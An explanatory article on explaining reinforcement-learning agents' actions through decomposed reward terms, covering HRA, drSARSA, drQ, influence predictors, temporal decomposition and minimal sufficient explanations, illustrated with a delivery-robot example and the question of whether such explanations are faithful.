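# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's actions by its reward terms, and whether the explanations are faithful

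## Reward terms, weights and what an explanation can be true of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step by standards the task's designer has set. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents to master difficult games and to control physical systems such as nuclear fusion reactors.

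The reward is usually a sum of terms, one for each of the designer's aims. A robot's reward might have one term for being punctual, one for saving energy and one for keeping clear of people. One way to explain an action is to list the terms that favoured it over some alternative and the terms that counted against it, with the size of each. Such a list can describe the reward correctly and still be wrong about how the agent chose the action.

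### The value of an action

The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. In a small task a table can hold the policy; in a larger one it is usually a neural network. Many actions pay off, or do damage, only later (a robot that turns into a crowded corridor loses no points at the turn), so training looks beyond the next step. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the standard definition of the return, the discounted sum of all rewards that follow time $t$:

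$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and when $\gamma$ is 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

The Q-value of an action, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. Q-learning, a classic training algorithm, keeps an estimate of this number for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state $s'$:

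$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The trained agent compares its estimates and takes the action with the highest one.

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used methods, as one of these algorithms. PPO training typically uses a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, but the trained policy can choose actions without it.

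### Reward terms, metrics and weights

A reward term is one named part of the reward, such as lateness or safety. Behind it stands a metric, the measured quantity in its own unit, and a weight, the number of reward points that the designer gives or takes per unit. With $m_i$ for the metrics and $w_i$ for the weights, the reward for one step is

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i \, m_i(s,a)$$

Some familiar test tasks already have rewards that are sums of separate terms. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split up the reward of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. Other terms subtract points for fuel used by the main and side engines. A further group guides learning towards a good approach by scoring the rocket's angle,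 its speed, its distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground. The reward for the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten terms.

The weights put minutes, watt-hours and other unlike quantities on one scale, and so set the rate at which the agent trades one for another. Changing the weights alone can change the agent's behaviour. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that, with identical traffic models, an algorithm suggests different routes depending on whether it optimises arrival time or fuel consumption.

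In this invented example, the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A delivery robot has to cross a building, either through a short, busy corridor or up a longer, nearly empty ramp. Its designer has given it three reward terms, for lateness, energy and near contacts. A near contact is a moment when the robot comes closer to a person than a set distance. The table shows the expected discounted total of each metric after each choice, and the resulting points.

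| Reward term | Weight | Corridor: metric | Corridor: points | Ramp: metric | Ramp: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | −1 per minute | 2 min | −2 | 6 min | −6 |
| Energy | −0.1 per Wh | 10 Wh | −1 | 16 Wh | −1.6 |
| Near contacts | −10 per near contact | 0.3 | −3 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Q-value | | | −6 | | −8.1 |

Each entry in the points columns, apart from the last row, is a term value, which is the discounted total that one reward term will contribute on average after an action if the agent then follows its policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the term values add up to the Q-value for any reward that is a sum of terms. The corridor's −6 is higher than the ramp's −8.1, so an agent that maximises this reward takes the corridor.

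The figure of 0.3 near contacts is an average, roughly three in every ten trips, and discounting makes the 2 minutes slightly less than the delay in clock time. The weights penalize one near contact as much as ten minutes of lateness or 100 watt-hours. Someone who thinks that penalty is too low is disputing a weight. Changing the weights would not address the objection of someone who has watched the corridor at midday and thinks 0.3 is too optimistic, because that figure is a forecast.

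### What the sum hides

An observer who sees only −6 and −8.1 learns that the corridor is better by 2.1 points, but not why. Very different trips can have the same total. A route with 5 minutes of lateness, 10 watt-hours and no near contacts would also come to −6, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either, although the people in the corridor might. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a car in a racing game, which may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. The Q-value is a single number and does not show which. Scores for whole runs are no more informative, because cumulative reward does not reveal the logic behind individual actions (*STACHE*, 2025).

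The weights alone do not explain the choice either, because a term's contribution also depends on how much of its metric the action will produce. Near contacts have by far the largest weight in the robot's reward, but lateness accounts for 6 of the ramp's 8.1 penalty points because the ramp adds many minutes and hardly any near contacts. Subtracting one action's term values in the table from the other's shows which terms count for and against an action.

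### Two ways for an explanation to be correct

Suppose the robot takes the corridor and its maker says, "The ramp would have made the delivery much later, and that outweighed the lower risk of near contacts." Either of two facts could make this explanation correct.

An objective-consistent explanation correctly describes the reward and what the action will earn under it on average. The maker's sentence is objective-consistent if the weights and forecasts in the table are right, which can be checked without looking inside the robot's policy.

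A faithful explanation correctly describes the computation that selected the agent's action. The term comes from research on language processing, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) offers a stricter version for robots that produce written reasoning before they act. The reasoning is faithful if it causally mediates the computation of the action, meaning that what the robot observes affects what it does through the stated steps. By that standard, the maker's sentence is faithful only if the policy represents lateness and near contacts and those representations affect the choice.

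*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that an objectively correct explanation can still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another line of reasoning. For instance, the robot's network might have learned to follow a floor colour that marked the better route throughout training.

Beechey and colleagues separate three things that an explanation of a reinforcement-learning agent can be about: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They find that earlier work often confused the three and so produced misleading explanations. Their method credits features of the state rather than reward terms, but the distinction applies to both. The robot's turn into the corridor is behaviour, the lateness that follows is an outcome, and a critic's estimate of that lateness is a prediction. An explanation computed from a poor critic is not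 even objective-consistent, though the arithmetic may be correct.

Both properties differ from being convincing, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. That degree is hard to measure because researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process and must rely on indirect measures, which can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

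### Reward terms among other kinds of explanation

Cheng and colleagues sort the methods for explaining these agents into four groups: those that find the input features behind a decision, such as regions of a camera image; those that pick out the critical moments in a run; those that trace behaviour back to training data; and those that make the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree. Explanation by reward terms fits none of the four well, because it explains an action by its future consequences. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, does include it: of 90 works that explain single actions, 10 do so through reward, and 8 of those split the reward into terms. The approaches can also be combined. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement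 Learning Agents*, pair reward terms, which explain one decision, with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent's behaviour by showing it in decisive states. For the delivery robot, a method based on input features might reveal a reliance on floor colour that no table of term values would show. The table is still needed to see what the designer was willing to trade for punctuality. Other kinds of explanation also raise doubts about faithfulness. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds that methods for describing a whole policy, which often draw on a limited set of recorded runs, typically lack a formal check on how closely the description matches the real decision process.

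### Who wants these explanations

The first explanations of this kind were meant for developers. Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for reinforcement-learning experts, in which a developer steps through a recorded run and inspects the total value and the separate term values of every action. In their case studies, this helped explain strange behaviour, find mistakes in an agent's preferences and show what the learning aids in the reward were doing. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends separate term values to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a critic together, and uses them to diagnose learning failures as the agent's design is revised. The developer of the delivery robot would notice that energy accounts for 1 of the corridor's 6 points. If the robot was supposed to spare its battery, the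 weight on energy is probably too small.

An operator instead has to decide whether to leave the agent in charge, overrule it or take it out of service. Beechey and colleagues ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a fusion reactor. An objective-consistent explanation is not enough for this purpose, because the operator has to anticipate what the agent will do in conditions that training did not cover. If the robot follows the colour of the floor, a new carpet may change its route even though every weight in the reward stays the same.

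Stakeholders are people whom the agent affects, or who answer for it, and who may object to its decisions. Some of them did not choose what the agent optimises and may never use it. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a town in California where drivers clog suburban roads partly because routing algorithms predict a short cut there that cannot carry the traffic. The residents of those roads are stakeholders, and so is a person whom the delivery robot brushes past in the corridor. An objective-consistent explanation gives them a weight they can object to, such as counting one near contact as equal to ten minutes of lateness. Only a faithful explanation can tell them whether the robot took any account of them on a particular afternoon, because that is a question about its computation.

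People who object to a system's objective need a record of how it was chosen and someone to receive their objections. Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep Reward Reports, which document what a system optimises, what the designers assumed when they chose that objective, and how both change after the system goes into use. Stakeholders and regulators could then examine the choices as well as the results. An explanation of a single action does not give them all of this by itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has the same title as Saulières's later survey, says that reward-based explanations may help laypeople see how objectives influence a policy's decisions, but concludes that people need further explanatory steps before they can act on the explanations. Researchers have seldom tested explanations of any kind on their intended users. Saulières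 counts 238 works on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, of which 55 included a user study.

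## How a separate value is learned for each reward term

The delivery robot's term values were given in its table. A real agent or its developer has to estimate them from experience. Ordinary training does not do this, because the algorithm adds the reward terms together at every step and learns from the total. The developer has to keep the terms separate and learn a value for each one. Several algorithms do this, but some produce values that do not describe any behaviour the agent ever shows.

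### Why the term values add up

Let $R_c$ be the part of the reward that comes from term $c$, weight included. The Q-value of an action under a policy $\pi$ is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

where every average is for the same action and the same policy $\pi$. The middle step only changes the order of addition, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, write out this derivation for an agent that picks its actions at random, and the algebra is the same for any other policy.

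The identity holds only if all the term values belong to the same policy. Suppose someone computed the robot's lateness for a policy that hurries and its near contacts for a policy that keeps away from people. Each figure could be correct, but their sum would not be the value of any trip the robot could make.

### Three update rules

Three algorithms for learning term values differ in a single detail. Each keeps an estimate $Q_c$ for every term and, once trained, takes the action with the highest sum of estimates. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ that pays $r_c$ points for term $c$, each applies the same correction:

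$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

The difference lies in $a'$, the action in the new state whose estimate stands in for everything that happens later.

| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ in the update for term $c$ | Policy that the term values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | $\arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$, the best action for term $c$ alone | A different policy for each term |
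| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, exploration included | The exploring policy of the training phase |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | $\arg\max_a \sum_k Q_k(s',a)$, the best action for the sum | The policy that maximises the sum |

To show how much this matters, the next table gives the values that each rule passes back from the junction between the corridor and the ramp to the robot's previous step, leaving out the discount. For drSARSA, the robot explores by picking one of the two routes at random on 10 per cent of its visits, so it takes the ramp 5 per cent of the time.

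| Reward term | HRA | drSARSA (average) | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | −2 | −2.2 | −2 |
| Energy | −1 | −1.03 | −1 |
| Near contacts | −0.5 | −2.875 | −3 |
| Sum | −3.5 | −6.105 | −6 |

HRA takes its values for lateness and energy from the corridor and its value for near contacts from the ramp. Its −3.5 is the score of a trip as fast as the corridor and as empty as the ramp, but the building has no such route. Because HRA chooses the best future separately for each term, the sum is never lower than the value of the best single future. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA therefore generally overestimates the true values, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

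Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain actions. It was meant for tasks where the total value is too complicated for a network to learn easily. A single term often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value simpler. In one of their tests, an agent had to eat five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, with one reward term for each of the ten possible fruit locations. HRA clearly outperformed a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network form of Q-learning, although both used the same network. HRA also beat human performance at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that the sum of separately optimised values generally differs from the optimal value, and accepted a good policy in place of the best one.

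A variant of HRA learns each term's value for an agent that moves at random. These values add up correctly because they share one policy, and HRA did best with them in the fruit task. They would still be useless for explaining the agent's actions, because the agent heads for the fruit instead of moving at random. Term values that add up therefore give a sound explanation only if the policy they share is also the one the agent follows.

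drSARSA fails this requirement in a milder way. It applies to reward terms a method that Russell and Zimdars published in 2003 for several cooperating agents. Its estimates converge to the correct term values of the policy that the agent follows during training, which includes occasional random actions. Developers usually switch these off once training ends. In the robot's case the difference is a tenth of a point, but it can be large wherever a single random step does serious damage. Reducing the exploration does not solve the problem, as Juozapaitis and colleagues explain, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

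drQ first finds the action that is best for the sum and then updates every term towards its own estimate for that action. Kok and Vlassis had proposed the rule in 2004, again for several agents, and Juozapaitis and colleagues put reward terms in the agents' place. The rule has also proved useful outside explanation. RD², a 2020 method for learning from several sources of reward, chooses the next action by the sum in the same way, according to the formulas in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021).

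### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the first proof that drQ learns the right term values. The theorem has two conditions, both standard for Q-learning. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates $\alpha_t$ must shrink at a suitable pace, so that $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ while $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$. Then, with probability 1,

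$$Q_c(s,a) \rightarrow Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{for every term } c \text{, state } s \text{ and action } a$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the whole reward. It follows that the sum converges to the optimal Q-value and that the agent ends up with an optimal policy. The result covers rejected actions too, so it supports both sides of a comparison between two actions.

Older convergence proofs for Q-learning already covered the sum. They rely on each update bringing the estimates, on average, closer to a fixed target. The estimate for a single term under drQ lacks this property early in training, because its target depends on which action currently has the highest sum, and that action keeps changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the property holds after a finite number of updates. Once the sum is accurate enough for the best action to stay the same, each term's estimate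 only has to approach its value under one fixed policy.

The theorem applies to agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action in a table. It does not extend to neural networks, where changing one estimate also shifts others. For larger tasks, Juozapaitis and colleagues propose drDQN, which applies the same rule to a DQN with a separate output for each term, but they do not have a proof for it. Exact ties are also a problem, because when two optimal routes have different term values, the term values of earlier steps depend on which route the agent later takes.

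### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues used CliffWorld, a task small enough to solve exactly, to measure how far learned term values differ from the true values. CliffWorld is a grid whose cells can hold cliffs, a monster, gold bars or treasure, with one reward term for each. The agent loses 10 points for a cliff, gains 10 for gold, and gains 1 or 15 for the two treasures. It moves north, south, east or west, and an episode ends when it reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure.

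The researchers trained network versions of all three algorithms, with five runs for each learning curve. At intervals, they extracted the policy the agent would follow at that point, computed its exact term values from the known rules of the grid, and averaged the absolute differences between the exact and learned values. For drDQN and the network version of drSARSA, the average difference fell almost to zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's learned values remained far from the exact values for its own policy, and it failed at the task.

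The good result for drSARSA suggests that the mismatch caused by exploration can be negligible in practice, at least on this map. The experiment provides less evidence about neural networks, because each network was linear and its input only marked the cell the agent occupied, which makes it equivalent to a table. drDQN's success here is therefore close to what the theorem already predicts.

HRA's failure is easiest to see in cell (3,4), directly below the treasure. The correct move is up, but the HRA agent moves right, hits the wall and stays in the cell until the episode runs out, collecting neither the treasure nor the gold. The reason is visible in the separate values but not in the totals. The treasure value is similar for every action, because the treasure would still be there a step later and the delay reduces its value by only 1 per cent at the study's discount factor of 0.99. The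 three moves that do not end the episode also have a positive gold value, because a policy that pursued only gold could still collect the bars among the cliffs. Moving up ends the episode and rules that out. The total for moving into the wall therefore includes value from both the treasure and the gold.

An explanation built from these values would read, "The agent moved right because it expected gold as well as treasure." This accurately describes how the agent chose, since HRA selects actions by this sum, but it is wrong about what the action earns. The explanation is therefore faithful but not objective-consistent, the reverse of the case of the robot that follows the colour of the floor.

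In Lunar Lander, the researchers had no exact values for comparison, but the separate values still revealed another fault. HRA's estimates for some penalties, such as the one for high velocity, were hugely positive, although a term that only subtracts points cannot have a positive value. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the optimisation algorithm used to train the networks. Early in training, its adaptive step sizes could push an estimate slightly above zero. Later updates used that estimate as part of their target, and the error grew. Nobody would have noticed it in the total, where positive values are normal. The case suggests a simple test for any set of term values. If a term contributes between $l$ and $u$ points per step, its value must lie between $l/(1-\gamma)$ and $u/(1-\gamma)$.

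### Adding term values to a finished agent

HRA and drQ both search for the action with the highest estimate, which is practical when the agent has a few actions but not when it has infinitely many, as a robot arm does if it can set each motor to any force. Later methods can handle such continuous actions. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes one, the Hybrid and Dynamic Policy Gradient, which builds on HRA and adjusts the terms' weights during training. In the actor-critic algorithms of *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a policy network supplies the next action, so every critic can learn the value of the same policy without searching for a maximum.

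The same idea works for an agent that has already learned from the sum alone. The developer freezes the policy $\pi$ and trains one extra critic per reward term on its behaviour:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

This rule averages over all possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probability of picking each, instead of using a single next action. HRA's random-policy variant is the special case in which every action has the same probability. For continuous actions, the developer can sample $a'$ from the policy instead of summing. The critics evaluate the policy without influencing it, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

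The method needs the separate reward for each term and experience with rejected actions, both of which ordinary logs may lack. Simulators already compute each term's reward before adding them up, so the developer mostly just has to save the values. Rejected actions take more work. If the delivery robot always takes the corridor, its log contains no data on the rewards that taking the ramp would have led to. The developer has to send the robot up the ramp occasionally, preferably in simulation, and then let the policy choose the later actions. The update remains valid because only the first action departs from the policy.

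The developer can check the new critics by comparing the sum of their predictions with the original critic's prediction or, better, with the rewards received in trial runs. The new critics predict the consequences of the policy's actions, but this does not establish that they explain why the policy chose those actions.

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use extra models of this kind to answer questions from people without AI expertise. They call the models influence predictors. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns alongside the agent from the agent's own experience, without affecting what the agent does. Its update target is

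$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so $U_c$ measures how strong a source of reward is at a given place, whether it is good or bad. The maximum is the same one used in HRA. Together, they make the predictor for a danger score a place by how soon an agent could run into the danger if it headed straight there. For the delivery robot, a near-contact predictor would be high at the corridor entrance even if the robot's policy always turned away. The predictor measures proximity and does not forecast how many near contacts the robot will have.

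When a user asks why the agent did not take another action, the system simulates two futures, one starting with the agent's action and one with the user's alternative. The agent's policy chooses every action after the first. The system then averages each predictor over the states along each path and reports the sources of reward that differ. It inserts a short text label for each source, such as falling down stairs, into a sentence template. A typical explanation is that going down would lead past dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer". For more complex tasks, a second format covers only a few steps after each action and lists the strongest influences there.

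Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. The simpler one, built with MiniGrid, has a goal and dangerous objects, so it used two predictors, one positive and one negative. The researchers subtracted the negative predictor's value from the positive one's for each action, and the action with the highest result matched the agent's action 72 per cent of the time. A classifier given the predictors' values as input reached 76 per cent. Agreement rose above 90 per cent close to the goal or a danger, where the predictors' values were high. The discount factors used in training may explain part of this pattern. The predictors used 0.5 and the agent 0.99, so an obstacle six steps away counted for only about 3 per cent of its full value in the predictors.

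The second world was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools to dig up a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked achievements such as collecting wood or building a furnace, along with penalties for making weapons and changes in health. The researchers added up the predictors' values with their proper signs and compared the total with the agent's own estimate of its future reward. The error (the root mean square of the percentage differences) averaged 3.13 per cent over nine runs, with a range of 2.45 to 3.82 per cent. All nine runs used the same trained agent on the same map, from different starting points.

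The close match is probably due largely to a change in training. In Crafter, the predictors learned with the same algorithm as the agent (PPO), the same discount factor and the same experience. Their critics therefore estimated something close to ordinary term values for the agent's behaviour, which should add up to the agent's total. The 3.13 per cent figure is good evidence that they do, but it doesn't show whether each of the 15 values is accurate, because an overestimate for wood can cancel an underestimate for iron. The figure also applies to states rather than to choices between actions. For action choices, the combined predictors matched the agent in 73 per cent of cases, and a classifier that had to pick among all 11 actions did so in 61 per cent, against 9 per cent for guessing.

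Two user studies tested whether the explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. In the MiniGrid study, 81 people watched an agent in three episodes and predicted which of two paths it would choose in each. The first episode was designed so that everyone would guess wrong and have something to learn. Afterwards, one group read Experiential Explanations, another saw a heatmap of the agent's values, a third read the average Q-value of each path, and a fourth was told only which path the agent took.

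| Group | Correct in both later episodes |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanations | 86% |
| Average Q-values | 67% |
| Heatmap | 63% |
| No explanation | 55% |

Each group had only about 20 people, and Experiential Explanations had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation but not over the other two kinds of explanation. Participants also rated them easier to understand than the heatmap or the Q-values.

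The Crafter study had 96 participants and gave clearer results. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that knowing Minecraft would not help. In the Experiential Explanations group, 41 per cent predicted the agent's choice correctly before seeing any explanation, and 72 per cent predicted a new choice correctly afterwards. A group that saw only the agent's total value for each option stayed at 28 per cent, and a group without explanations fell from 38 to 34 per cent. People who read the explanations were also better at ranking the influences on the agent, but they were not significantly more satisfied overall. One participant answered every question correctly but complained of not knowing the agent's goal.

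The studies support telling people which sources of reward lie along each path. They do not show that influence predictors are the best way to do this, since no group saw ordinary term values. A sentence saying that one path loses more points to dangerous objects might have worked as well, and would have had a definite meaning under the agent's reward.

### When each reward arrives

A term value adds up one term's rewards from the next second to the distant future. The corridor's −3 for near contacts could come entirely from the crowded doorway at its entrance or build up gradually along its length, and the two cases need different fixes. Some methods therefore split value by time step as well. Temporal Reward Decomposition (Towers et al., 2024) changes the agent's value network to predict each of the next several rewards separately instead of only their sum.

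Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent alone and train separate models to explain it. The user supplies a state, an action, the policy and an outcome of interest, which can be a reward term or an event such as running out of fuel. For each future step $h$ up to a chosen horizon, the method returns the average outcome at that step, or the probability of the event. If $R^\pi_{h,c}(s,a)$ is the expected reward for term $c$ after $h$ steps, then

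$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R^\pi_{h,c}(s,a)$$

so the single Q-value becomes a table with one row per term and one column per time step.

Learning the entry for step $h$ directly would require recorded runs in which the policy chose every action after the first. To avoid this, Ruggeri and colleagues learn a series of values $Q_0, Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, each covering one more step than the last. The expected outcome at step $h$ is then $(Q_h - Q_{h-1})/\gamma^h$. Each value builds on the one before it and can be learned from exploratory behaviour. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, again only for tables. The horizon $H$ has to be long enough for the task. For rewards between −1 and 1, the part of the value beyond $H$ steps can be as large as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, which for 30 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 is 74 out of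 a possible 100.

Ruggeri and colleagues' test case is a simulated taxi that must deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it stuck in traffic, which still uses fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows a likely pickup at steps 4 and 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 and 10. With 9 units, it shows the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at about step 18 or later. In another state, the preferred move has a roughly 50 per cent chance of leaving the taxi out of fuel at step 6. A table of term values would list this risk as an undiscounted penalty of about −50, which could equally mean a certain loss of 50 points. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could use such forecasts to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

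The taxi's world is small enough for exact calculation, so the researchers could check the forecasts over 10,000 episodes. Mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, but the largest single errors in probability reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Explaining why the taxi did not go another way relies on the forecasts for the rejected action, where the worst errors occurred.

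## From the values of reward terms to reasons for an action

With a value for every reward term after every action, a developer can turn a choice into reasons by subtraction. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation (RDX). If the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state $s$, the contribution of reward term $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

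and the RDX lists the contributions of all the terms. A positive contribution is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. The term values of each action add up to its Q-value, so the contributions add up to the difference between the two Q-values.

For the delivery robot, lateness contributes −2 − (−6) = +4 points in favour of the corridor, and energy contributes −1 − (−1.6) = +0.6. Near contacts contribute −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5, which favours the ramp. These differences add up to the corridor's lead of 2.1 points.

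Subtraction removes whatever the two actions have in common. If the designer added 50 points for completing the delivery, that term would be far larger than the others in both Q-values, but it would add almost nothing to the difference between them, because the robot completes the delivery on either route. An RDX therefore always compares two actions, and the same turn into the corridor would have different reasons if the alternative were to wait at the junction.

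### The smallest set of sufficient reasons

A reward with a dozen terms produces a dozen reasons, more than most people want to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has two parts. To find them, a program first adds up everything that counts against the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of favourable contributions whose sum exceeds $d$. The program takes the favourable contributions from the largest down and stops as soon as they outweigh the drawbacks. The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why none of these reasons could be left out. Let $v$ be the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

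$$v = \sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of drawbacks whose combined size exceeds $v$.

For the robot, the corridor's drawbacks total $d$ = 2.5. Lateness alone contributes 4, so MSX⁺ contains only lateness. Removing it leaves $v$ = 0, which near contacts exceed at 2.5, so the explanation omits energy. The corridor saves enough time to outweigh the extra near contacts, which would otherwise have led the robot to take the ramp.

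Energy would return to the explanation if the penalty for near contacts were larger. At 17 points per near contact instead of 10, the drawback grows to 17 × 0.25 = 4.25 points. Lateness alone no longer outweighs it, but lateness and energy together do, with 4.6 points. Now $v$ is 4, which is less than the 4.25 points for near contacts, so the small saving in energy is necessary.

The definition needs a special rule for an action that is better on every term. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are then empty, but their strict inequality rules this out, because an empty set sums to zero, which does not exceed $d = 0$. A program that follows the formula would select the largest advantage and then find no drawback to compare with it.

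An MSX can also leave out real drawbacks. Suppose the corridor route also lost 0.4 points for noise. The MSX would stay the same, because near contacts are already enough to make lateness a necessary reason. Someone who works beside the corridor would need the full RDX to learn about the noise.

### An earlier version for planners

Minimal sufficient explanations come from work on planning. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained the recommendations of programs that are given the probabilities and rewards of their task in advance. Each term in such an explanation is a level of reward multiplied by the expected number of times the plan reaches it, with later visits discounted. A template turns the term into a sentence, for example that taking two particular courses is likely to lead a student to six completed courses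 "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action".

Khan and colleagues require more of an explanation than Juozapaitis and colleagues do. The selected terms must prove that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if each omitted term took its lowest possible reward. With $t_i$ for the terms, $\lambda_i$ for the expected number of visits and $\underline{r}_i$ for the lowest reward, the program selects the first $k$ terms for which

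$$\sum_{i\le k} t_i + \sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\,\underline{r}_i > Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

An MSX compares only two actions. It uses the drawbacks that the agent predicted, rather than the worst possible ones, and shows them to the reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that the predicted drawbacks are better suited to explaining the agent, because its preferences rest on those predictions, and that the older worst-case rule produces longer explanations.

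As a simplified example, suppose the robot's worst possible totals are −10 points for lateness, −2 for energy and −20 for near contacts. If an explanation names only lateness, the corridor is guaranteed only −2 − 2 − 20 = −24 points, far below the ramp's −8.1. Naming near contacts as well raises the guarantee to −7, which is enough to show that the corridor is better. The proof therefore includes near contacts, even though they count against the corridor.

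The explanations were still short in practice. In a course-advising task, one of the four possible terms was enough for 134 starting states, and the other 48 needed two. For a program that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, explanations needed between two and six of 19 terms in 382 states. Close decisions needed more terms. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best one where one term was enough, and 81 per cent where two were necessary. When Khan and colleagues showed the explanations to 37 students, many wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. The researchers extended the system to show the same terms for both choices side by side, which comes close to an RDX.

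### Weight and importance

The robot chose the corridor because it saves four minutes and adds, on average, only a quarter of a near contact, even though near contacts have the largest weight in its reward.

The ranking of the weights depends on their units. If the designer measures lateness in hours and energy in kilowatt-hours, the weights become 60 per hour, 100 per kilowatt-hour and 10 per near contact. This reverses the order of the three weights but does not change the robot's decisions. Contributions do not have this problem because they are all in reward points.

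Importance has no single definition, and the robot's three terms score differently under different measures.

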